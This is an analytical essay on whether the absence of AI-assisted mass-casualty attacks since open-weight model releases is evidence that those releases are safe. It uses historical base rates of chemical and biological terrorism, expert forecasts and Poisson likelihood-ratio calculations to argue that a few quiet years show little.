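# Low base rates of mass-casualty attacks and what a few quiet years after open AI releases can show

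## What does it mean that no catastrophe has followed open releases?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can run it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, so the developer can watch for abuse, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these powers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but can't undo the release. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose GLM models are among the strongest open-weight models.

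The fear is that an open-weight model will help somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack, one that deliberately kills or injures many people. Writers use different casualty thresholds, so a count of such attacks means little without its threshold. So far nobody has traced a biological, chemical or cyber catastrophe to an open-weight model. As late as October, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treated the first major attack of this kind as still to come and made nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen.

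The absence of attacks traced to open models doesn't show that no attacker has used one. Tse and colleagues point out that developers who release weights can no longer see how people use them or attribute a particular misuse to its source. A mass-casualty attack would hardly go unnoticed, but the attacker's use of a model on their own computer might.

### The lag as time to prepare

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in a downloadable one, and estimates of it vary with the capability and the test. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months for general capability in May 2026, and at six to seven months for hacking skills in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,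 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other fields, so these estimates do not establish the lag for biology.

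Several writers treat these months as time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so keeping a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands permanently would take ever more intrusive policing. Society instead gets a limited period in which it knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies secure their networks. AISI likewise describes the lag in cyber capability as preparation time for defenders. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders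 have something like six months before open-weight models catch up at finding bugs.

All of this assumes that something dangerous arrives when the buffer ends, and a sceptic can use the quiet record to question that. Toner judged that the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. If the lag is well under two years, the sceptic can say, such buffers have begun to close without the disasters they were meant to prevent, so perhaps there was less to prepare for than people thought.

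### Who finds the quiet reassuring

Few people put that thought in writing under their own name. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes nearest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, and some commentators called for limits on open models. Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had already called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld those of GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4. Both waves of alarm, Lambert wrote, "came and went". But Lambert does not rely much on this history. Lambert also calls a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a "total blessing", considers the threat to computer networks far more tangible than the earlier worries about biology, and accepts that hacking may yet make some releases "morally grey".

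Other defenders of open models rely on the record only by implication. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from some two dozen companies and organisations, concedes that open weights carry real risks but asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. The letter never mentions the absence of attacks, but under its proposed standard that absence would weigh heavily against restrictions, since a harm that has not happened is hard to demonstrate. The AI scientist Yann LeCun told a United Nations meeting that the dangers of hacking and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated", according to a transcript published in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). LeCun gave no history of attacks or near misses in support.

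The full argument that open models are safe because no catastrophe has followed their release is a reconstruction. It runs roughly like this: capable models have been available for download for some time; if they were dangerous, somebody would have used one to kill many people by now; nobody has; so they are not very dangerous.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "by now". Suppose a family stops locking its front door, on a street where burglars break into any given house about once in fifty years. A year later, nothing is missing. That is not yet evidence that leaving the door unlocked is harmless, because a year without a burglary was likely whether or not anyone locked it. If the family also had a working camera over the porch, and a full year of footage showed no stranger coming near the door, that would be some evidence that the unlocked door had attracted nobody. Strangers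 approach a door more often than burglars break in, and the camera would have recorded them.

### The low-base-rate argument

The case against reading much into the quiet record generalises the family's first year. Its parts are scattered over several authors, and in premises it comes to this:

1. Biological and chemical mass-casualty attacks have a low base rate. A base rate is how often an event has happened per year in a stated reference class, before anyone considers a new factor.
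2. A capable open-weight model would multiply that rate by a limited factor.
3. A very low rate multiplied by a limited factor is still low. Over a short observation window (the period after a release in which people look for harm), quiet is almost as probable with the added danger as without it.
4. An observation that is almost equally probable under two hypotheses gives little reason to prefer either.

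A quiet year or two is therefore almost as likely if open releases added danger as if they did not, which makes it weak evidence either way. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is close to 1.

The conclusion is hard to dispute if the premises are true, and the words "limited factor" are the part most open to dispute. If open models had made such attacks a thousand times more frequent, a quiet year would be very surprising, so the record is strong evidence against forecasts of that size. It doesn't rule out moderate forecasts. The argument also applies only to rare kinds of attack. Criminals break into computers every day, so the first premise is false for hacking, and the record there can provide stronger evidence.

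Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He guessed that releasing them openly would raise the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. He takes COVID-19 to have killed about 30 million people, and arrives at roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. (Thirty million times 0.1% is only 30,000, so the larger figure implies a chance nearer 0.3%, if pandemics of that size account for nearly all the deaths.) The estimate, which he makes clear is a guess, depends mostly on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. At either 0.1% or 0.3% a year, a decade without a man-made pandemic would be the expected result, even though the expected death toll would be enormous. Greenblatt did not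 favour campaigning against such releases, because open models help research into what he considers a larger danger, the loss of human control over AI.

The time since a model's release also overstates exposure, which is the part of the observation window in which a capable model was in use and an attack could have been completed and noticed. A would-be attacker has to find the model, decide to act, gather materials and probably fail a few times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the people most worried about biological attacks, but he does not expect them immediately. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he says he would bet against attacks "the instant it becomes widely possible" to carry them out, and that the serious risk accumulates across millions of people and a few years. Someone who holds that view has no reason to revise it after a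 first year without an attack.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond the Binary*, for a reason that has little to do with base rates. They grant that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but write that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". They argue that open models keep getting stronger, so a good record for last year's model is a poor guide to next year's, and a government that waits for clear harm may act too late. This is a sound point about forecasting, but it does not show that the absence of catastrophe is uninformative about models people have already had for a while.

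The low-base-rate argument doesn't show that open models are dangerous either. It only removes one reason to think they are safe, so the burden of proof remains on people who want to restrict open release, where the blogger 1a3orn wanted it. In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, 1a3orn went through every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about restricting open release, and judged that none of them gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The essay sets two tests. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model can supply information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If the other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. Both tests concern uplift, which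 is how much a model improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it.

1a3orn does not appeal to the absence of attacks, and would gain little by doing so. We should expect a quiet record whether uplift is close to zero or Greenblatt's guess is right. The two disagree about a great deal, but the record since their essays appeared cannot settle their dispute. That depends on other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on what novices achieve with a model's help.

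### The reply from warning signs

Someone who finds the quiet years reassuring can accept all this and still argue that people should count precursors instead of attacks, though that argument also depends on assumptions. Precursors are events that come before an attack and happen more often, such as attempts, suspicious purchases or requests for instructions.

1. Attacks are preceded by more frequent events.
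2. If open-weight models added danger, more people would try, or would get further before they gave up or police caught them, and the number of precursors would rise.
3. The detection probability, which is the chance that a precursor which occurs is noticed and enters a record, is high enough for such a rise to show.

If the records then show no rise, that is evidence against the added danger. A year or two of records can be enough, because if the danger were real, we would expect enough extra events in that time for their absence to be surprising.

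Nobody in this debate states the reply in quite this form either, but Scott Alexander relies on something very close to it in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He argues against spending political effort on a pre-emptive ban, because a smaller "foreshock" will probably come before any large disaster and governments will react to it. He reasons that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median number of deaths on Wikipedia's list of incidents without state involvement is zero. Before AI makes such people a thousand times more effective, he argues, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a much harsher critic of open weights, also expects smaller disasters from deliberate misuse first, "if the onset is not too sudden" (*AI #179 Part 2*).

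Alexander means this as advice about when to act. But if small AI-assisted attacks reliably precede large ones, each year without a small one should also slightly lower people's estimate of the risk of a large one.

Alexander also raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempts between a doubling of effectiveness and a thousandfold increase. This applies the low-base-rate argument to the foreshock. Alexander thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent and deadlier at the same time, and adds that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

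The crux is whether frequency and deadliness rise together, and they may not. A model might make the few people who already want to commit such an attack more competent without adding to their number. Attempts would then stay as rare as before but succeed more often, and a count of attempts would not show the change. Greenblatt raises the related possibility that a few early incidents with heavy media coverage might lead others to imitate AI-assisted bioterrorism, as has happened with mass shootings. The surge in attempts would then come after the first successful attacks, too late to warn of them.

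Those who want to use the lag for preparation cannot simply dismiss the reply. Toner accepts, as one step in the case for worry, that there are enough bad actors for us to assume some will attempt attacks. Anyone who assumes this should be a little surprised if years pass and no attempts come to light, unless something keeps them hidden. Attempts that use open-weight models can stay hidden because, as AISI notes, people can run copies on private systems that no one else can monitor. The developer then has no log of a request for instructions, and investigators may learn of it only if they seize the machine. A purchase from a supplier who checks customers is easier to notice, whichever model the buyer consulted.

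## How often have biological and chemical attacks killed many people?

The premise of the low-base-rate argument is that biological and chemical mass-casualty attacks are rare. Nobody seriously disputes this for attacks by terrorists, cults and criminals, as opposed to governments, but the rate varies enormously depending on what people count. The three main databases all come from START, a terrorism research centre based at the University of Maryland, and rely on public sources such as news reports.

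### What the databases count

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers attacks since 1970 with every kind of weapon. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and Hart, 2021) counted 347 chemical attacks with 921 deaths and 31 biological attacks with 9 deaths in the database from 1970 to 2018. These attacks made up less than 0.3% of the database. The GTD includes only incidents that meet a definition of terrorism, and it excludes plots that police stopped before any attack. Collection has also been uneven. The US State Department had paid for most of it since 2012, but Erin Miller, who manages the database, announced in 2018 that the contract had ended without a replacement.

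The second database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) cases and leaves out crimes with personal motives. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. An event need not be an attack. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) described an early version with 88 events in the United States. Of these, 47 were attacks, 35 were plots or failed attempts to get an agent, and six were cases where somebody had an agent but did not use it.

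START has since merged its older collections into a new set, whose main part is the Violent Non-State Actor (VNSA) CBRN Event database. It covers many of the same events as POICN, so adding the two totals would count many events twice. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of these used a biological agent, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces and that cannot spread from person to person. In 65 attacks, the agent itself is known to have killed somebody. (Binder gives this as 31.3% of attacks, but 65 out of 284 is 22.9%.) At least 546 people died over the whole period.

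Binder acknowledges that some events become public only years later. START's researchers go back to add them, so the most recent years tend to look quieter than they were. More than a third of the identified perpetrators operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mostly to the country's relatively open courts. The researchers' last round of collection stopped at June 2024, and the database was last updated on 31 December 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* page. It therefore holds nothing on the past two years, when open-weight models were at their strongest.

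Leaving out ordinary crime also excludes a lot of harm from the count. START has begun a separate criminal database, which is still small. Its 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Binder found twelve individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in all, and all twelve had a criminal motive.

Death tolls are less reliable than counts of attacks. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) also uses the GTD and counts 353 chemical incidents, close to the earlier 347, but it reports 44 deaths where Tin and colleagues report 921. It lists seven deaths from the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, while *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) gives 12, NPR Illinois (2013) gives 13, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*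 gives 14. Examining the large attacks individually is therefore a better way to find out how often attacks kill many people.

### Attacks by number of deaths

Johnston's personal website lists chemical and biological attacks up to 2017. The largest biological attack on the list not carried out by a government took place in Oregon in 1984. Members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and injured 17.

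The chemical attacks were deadlier. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Its sarin attack in Tokyo the next year killed about a dozen and injured more than 5,000. In Iraq, insurgents set off 15 bombs with chlorine tanks in 2006 and 2007. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a review article, says these attacks killed 115 people, but Johnston notes that most died from the explosions. The Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. Its attack on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 injured about 600 people and killed one, a small child.

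The table below counts single attacks by non-state groups and individuals from 1970 to 2017 (48 years). The figure for chemical attacks with at least one death covers 1990 to 2024 instead.

| Deaths in one attack | Biological attacks | Per year | Chemical attacks | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 (anthrax letters) | 0.02 | up to 65 | up to 1.9 |
| At least 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 (Jonestown 1978, Zamboanga 1987, Ormancik 1994, Tokyo 1995, Kasese 2000) | 0.10 |
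| At least 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 (Jonestown, Kasese) | 0.04 |
| At least 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Binder's figure of 65 covers all agents, so a few of those attacks belong in the biological column. The Kasese attack comes from *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Pepper and colleagues, 2021), and the other large attacks come from Johnston. All the counts for attacks with ten or more deaths are minimums. Johnston gives one total for all the chlorine bombings and another, 53 deaths, for nine poisonings of Afghan police, and one or two of these attacks may have passed ten deaths. Some of Binder's twelve criminals, who killed 17 people each on average, may also have passed ten.

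Both attacks with more than 100 deaths took place inside cults. At Jonestown in Guyana, 913 members of the People's Temple died of poison in what Johnston calls a mass suicide, although 276 of them were children. At Kasese in Uganda, 200 people died in a cult-related mass murder. Tin, Pepper and colleagues describe Kasese as the deadliest chemical event in the GTD, so their data cannot include Jonestown. Excluding the two cult cases, three attacks killed ten or more people, about one every 16 years, and none killed 100. These lower figures are the relevant ones for AI-assisted terrorism, because people who fear it mostly have in mind attacks on strangers.

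### How the rate moves with the definition

These rates cover only deaths, and mass-casualty attacks are much more common if injuries are included. Johnston lists eight single chemical attacks since 1970 that killed or injured at least 100 people, and the Kasese attack brings the total to nine, or about one every five years. The Oregon biological attack would also count. Two attacks caused more than 1,000 casualties each: the one in Tokyo, and a fire that Islamic State fighters started at a sulphur mine near Mosul in 2016, which injured 1,500 people and killed two.

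Hoaxes and failures can inflate a count just as much. Tucker analysed a Monterey Institute database that included both, and found 121 biological incidents from 1960 to early 1999, about three a year. Only nine of them hurt anyone. Eight of those were crimes, which killed 29 people in total, and the ninth was the Oregon attack. The FBI went from opening about a dozen CBRN cases a year to opening 181 in 1998, and about 80% of these were hoaxes. Many of the hoaxers were imitating a widely reported anthrax scare, so a count like this mostly reflects how much people are talking about anthrax.

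*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a tally of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. For its own calculations, the paper assumes one incident a year with "up to tens of deaths". Only one of the 42 incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anyone, so one a year is not the rate of deadly attacks.

The choice of years matters because a few groups account for most of the attacks. Binder finds three surges: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A spike in 1998 comes from 22 events that the Chinese government attributed to one group. At least 43% of attacks took place during an insurgency. The VNSA database records an average of 17 events a year over its whole span, but no more than ten in any year since 2017. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found a similar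 fall in chemical incidents, from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. The decline began well before anyone could download a capable model, so a researcher who compares the years after open releases with the long-run average will find a drop that the releases did not cause.

Even the surges are hard to measure. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack 2017) reports at least 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State in about three years, though many of the reports lack independent confirmation. The VNSA database lists only 51 attacks in Iraq and Syria by all groups in 35 years, so it must be missing at least 25 of Strack's. Adding them would raise its total of 284 by 9% or more. The table's rows for ten or more deaths would hardly change, since very few of these attacks killed that many people.

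Governments have killed far more people with these weapons than terrorists have. Our World in Data's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* puts the total since the First World War above 100,000. Johnston gives 5,000 deaths for the Iraqi attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 and 1,429 for the Syrian attack on the suburbs of Damascus in 2013. Including just those two would raise the rate of chemical attacks with at least 1,000 deaths from zero to 0.04 a year. This base rate should exclude state attacks, because a government with its own chemists and aircraft has little need of a downloadable model. But state attacks do show that chemical weapons can kill thousands of people, so a physical limit on the weapons doesn't explain why terrorists haven't carried out attacks that deadly.

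### Why there are so few

An AI model can only change the rate of mass-casualty attacks if it changes whatever has kept that rate low. The rate is low partly because very few people want to kill at random. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) uses Global Terrorism Database figures for 2010 to 2019 to calculate that there were 1.45 terrorist attacks of any kind per million people per year worldwide, and 0.3 per million in Western countries. Most of these attacks killed nobody. Groups with political aims usually want something from the survivors, so killing indiscriminately would not serve them.

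People who want to kill have easier ways than bioweapons. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. Olvera's essay, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, lists nine factors that they say make bioweapons rare. Its main point is that bioweapons are bad weapons as well as hard to make. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating friends beforehand would give the plan away. A bomb, a gun or a chemical weapon is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

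Actual plots partly support this. Binder identified 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, started with ricin and switched to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney, however, abandoned a chemical plan in 2017, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to chemicals when that failed. Strack adds that the chlorine in the Iraqi truck bombs made them no deadlier than the explosives alone, which gives bombers a good reason not to use it.

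The third obstacle is that the work is difficult. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but Tucker records that it failed in all ten of its attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin over cities. The Islamic State held Mosul, with its laboratories and industrial chemicals, but as far as Strack could find, it never produced anything more advanced than low-grade mustard agent. Binder concludes that most groups and individuals in the START data had no significant chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare and done only by criminals with inside access.

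Olvera doubts that AI has changed much so far. Models make some of the biology easier, but they also make bombs and cyberattacks easier, so attackers have no new reason to choose a biological weapon. This argument is persuasive for attackers with ordinary aims. It is less persuasive for the very rare people at the center of the worry, who want as many deaths as possible and don't care who dies, because a disease that nobody can aim or stop would suit them well. Olvera also allows that the situation could change, for instance if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or if economic upheaval produced more people with a grudge.

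### How many people could already do it

Olvera gives two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, began with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students in the life sciences. Sharkey assumed that 75% of them have the basic laboratory skills, that 20–30% of those have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of the remainder could work out the method from published papers. This gave 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and including private companies would multiply the figure by 1.5 to 3. (The first two assumptions together leave 15,000 to 22,500 people, where the essay has 20,000 to 30,000, so the university figure should be nearer 5,000 to 7,500.)

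Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with a larger pool of 400,000 to 700,000 people because it included technicians and scientists in industry. Montague then assumed that only one in ten knows how to get a working virus from an assembled genome, only one laboratory in ten has the equipment, and only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take. That leaves 40 to 70 people.

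Most of the gap comes from the last assumption. Without it, Montague's method gives 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. According to Olvera, the two disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce the working virus and whether colleagues would notice somebody using the laboratory at night. An AI model can help much more with production, by explaining a method, than with avoiding colleagues' notice.

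The estimates also give a rough idea of how much a model could increase the number of capable people. If it supplied all the missing knowledge and changed nothing else, Sharkey's figure would triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. Increases of that size fit the low-base-rate argument's premise that a capable open-weight model would multiply the rate of attacks by a limited factor. However, both experts counted only people who already work in or around laboratories. If a model could bring complete outsiders up to the same level, the number could grow by much more, and neither estimate gives an upper limit for that growth.

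### Many biologists, few attacks

People who doubt that models add much danger often point to the number of biologists. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says there that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. It would go further than her comment to conclude that skill is not the barrier, and that a model that supplies it would therefore change little.

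We can test that step with rosehadshar's rates. If 30,000 people, the top of Sharkey's range, were as prone to terrorism as anyone else in the West, they would carry out 0.009 attacks a year with weapons of any kind, or one every 110 years. Montague's 70 people would carry out one in almost 50,000 years. Even if every American who earned a biology doctorate in the past 25 years had the necessary skill, a pool of around 250,000, we would expect one attack about every 13 years, and most terrorists would choose a bomb. Biologists may be more or less violent than average, and rosehadshar's rates for different groups range from 0.01 to 57 per million. But there would probably be almost no biological attacks by biologists over a few decades, whether a willing biologist would find the work easy or nearly impossible. We can therefore learn very little about the barrier from the number of biologists.

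The record of past attacks is also a poor guide to the people a model would help most, those who have the motive but lack the skill. There are more of them, judging by the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds, which in the 2010s averaged 274 a year in Western countries and about 10,600 worldwide. If chemical and biological weapons became easy to make and use, attackers would probably choose them more often, since difficulty is part of the reason they now do so in under 0.3% of attacks. The databases don't show how much that share would rise. If it stayed the same, the West would see less than one such attack a year.

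The limited evidence on perpetrators' education differs by weapon. Of Binder's twelve criminals who killed five or more people, only one is known to have had an advanced education, so someone with ordinary schooling can evidently kill several people with poison. START's database of perpetrators covers 541 people, but their education is known in only 148 cases. Of those 148, 54 had at least some postgraduate study, a far larger share than in the general population, although reporters may be more likely to mention a suspect's education when the suspect has a degree.

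Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological weapons attacks in all of history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back. The anthrax letters are the only biological terrorist attack since 1970 that both Olvera and Millett & Snyder-Beattie accept as fatal. Johnston names the attacker as Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher for the US Army, but adds a question mark.

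## How much should one or two quiet years change an estimate?

How much a quiet year or two should change an estimate depends on how often mass-casualty attacks would happen if open releases added no danger, and how often they would happen if the releases did. We can calculate the size of the change from these two rates, but not just from the fact that such attacks are rare.

### From a yearly rate to a likelihood ratio

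Suppose that attacks of some kind happen at a constant average rate of r per year, and that one attack doesn't change the chance of another. Statisticians call this a Poisson process.

Cut each year into n intervals so short that two attacks never fall in the same one. An interval contains an attack with probability r/n and stays empty with probability 1 − r/n. T years contain nT intervals, so the chance that they all stay empty is 1 − r/n multiplied by itself nT times. As n grows, this product approaches a simple formula:

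P(no attack in T years) = exp(−rT)

If we count only the anthrax letters, fatal biological attacks happen at a rate of about 0.02 a year. At that rate, the chance of two years without one is exp(−0.04), or 96%, where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

Now write r₀ for the rate without added danger and r₁ for the rate with it. The likelihood ratio for a quiet period is then

exp(−r₀T) / exp(−r₁T) = exp((r₁ − r₀)T)

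How much a quiet period should change an estimate depends on the absolute difference between the two attack rates, not on how many times larger one is. If a model makes a once-in-a-thousand-years attack ten times more frequent, the annual rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and nobody could notice this in a human lifetime. But a few quiet months would be enough to cast doubt on a claim that a model had made a yearly attack ten times more frequent.

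Bayes' rule then shows how much the likelihood ratio should change a belief. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that open releases added danger starts with odds of 1 to 1. After a quiet period, they divide those odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 would lower their estimate from 50% to about 9%.

### What the experts' own numbers imply

The most useful pair of rates comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong tournament records. It asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline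 and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

The difference is 1.2 percentage points a year. Over two years the likelihood ratio is exp(0.012 × 2), or about 1.02. Two years without such an epidemic have a probability of 99.4% at the lower rate and 97.0% at the higher one. Somebody who started with a 50% belief that the risk had risen to 1.5% should now hold that belief at 49.4%. To reach a likelihood ratio of 10, the world would need about 190 quiet years. (Even this is generous to the quiet record, because it counts both years in full as exposure.)

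These inputs are open to criticism because the survey asked about AI in general, not about open-weight models. It also asked what experts would believe if AI passed a test, which differs slightly from how much danger the AI would cause, because an early pass would also be evidence of fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in a summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that OpenAI's o3 model had passed the test by April 2025, matching the virologists, while most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore already put the risk at 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a later panel after o3's result, the panel still gave a median of 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing an experiment with novices.

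In that later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The second figure is 200 times the first, yet the likelihood ratio between them after two quiet years is again only 1.02. The forecasts also covered more than attacks, because the survey counted laboratory accidents as "human-caused". If the 2025 survey used the term in the same way, the rates for deliberate attacks must be lower still, and a quiet period is even less informative about them.

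Other estimates also give ratios close to 1. In Luca Righetti's model of lone attackers, from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which again gives a ratio of about 1.02. Greenblatt guesses that openly releasing a dangerous model would add something like 0.1% a year, which gives 1.002.

The 2025 survey also tested a policy that included closing the weights. Experts first imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. They then supposed that governments required the strongest models to stay closed, companies protected those models against misuse, and firms selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Their median estimate fell to 0.4%. These figures imply that the three measures together would prevent roughly one epidemic every 120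 years. That is a large benefit if each epidemic kills over 100,000 people, but two years is too short to detect it.

The result depends on the kind of attack. The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates, using historical rates of biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups and individuals where those rates exist. Each row assumes two years without an attack of that kind.

| Event | Yearly rate without and with added danger | Likelihood ratio after 2 quiet years | A 50% belief falls to | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 |
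|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, expert medians | 0.003 and 0.015 | 1.02 | 49.4% | 190 |
| Fatal biological attack, rate doubles | 0.02 and 0.04 | 1.04 | 49.0% | 115 |
| Chemical attack with at least 10 deaths, rate doubles | 0.10 and 0.20 | 1.22 | 45.0% | 23 |
| Fatal biological attack, rate rises tenfold | 0.02 and 0.20 | 1.43 | 41.1% | 13 |
| Mass-casualty attack of any kind, surge to one a year | 0.003 and 1 | 7.3 | 12.0% | 2.3 |

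A doubling of any of these rates would be serious, yet two quiet years would barely be evidence against it. Two quiet years would not make the tenfold rise look doubtful either, though ten would.

### What two quiet years do refute

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row describes a forecast that two quiet years substantially weaken. Some people feared that capable open models would soon lead to a mass-casualty attack every year. If attacks came once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in two years would be exp(−2), or 13.5%. Someone who had given this surge a 10% chance and otherwise expected almost no attacks should now give it about 1.5%. For a surge to three attacks a year, roughly a thousand times the experts' baseline, the likelihood ratio against it is about 400, and hardly anyone could still believe in it.

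Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) gave them a shortcut. If none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" for more than 30 patients, and urge surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above 3%, but the risk could still be 2%.

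The 3 comes from using the usual 95% confidence level. If attacks happen at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so r = 3/T. Two quiet years therefore exclude only rates above 1.5 attacks a year. Excluding the experts' higher figure of 1.5% a year would take 200 quiet years.

The bound is the highest rate that the quiet record does not rule out, which is far from a best estimate. Multiplying 1.5 attacks a year by 100,000 deaths per attack gives 150,000 expected deaths a year, a figure with no basis in past events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations or decisions, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several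 bounds compounds the pessimism. If two years pass with no biological, chemical or cyber catastrophe, three separate bounds of 1.5 add up to 4.5 a year, but applying the rule once to all three kinds together gives 1.5.
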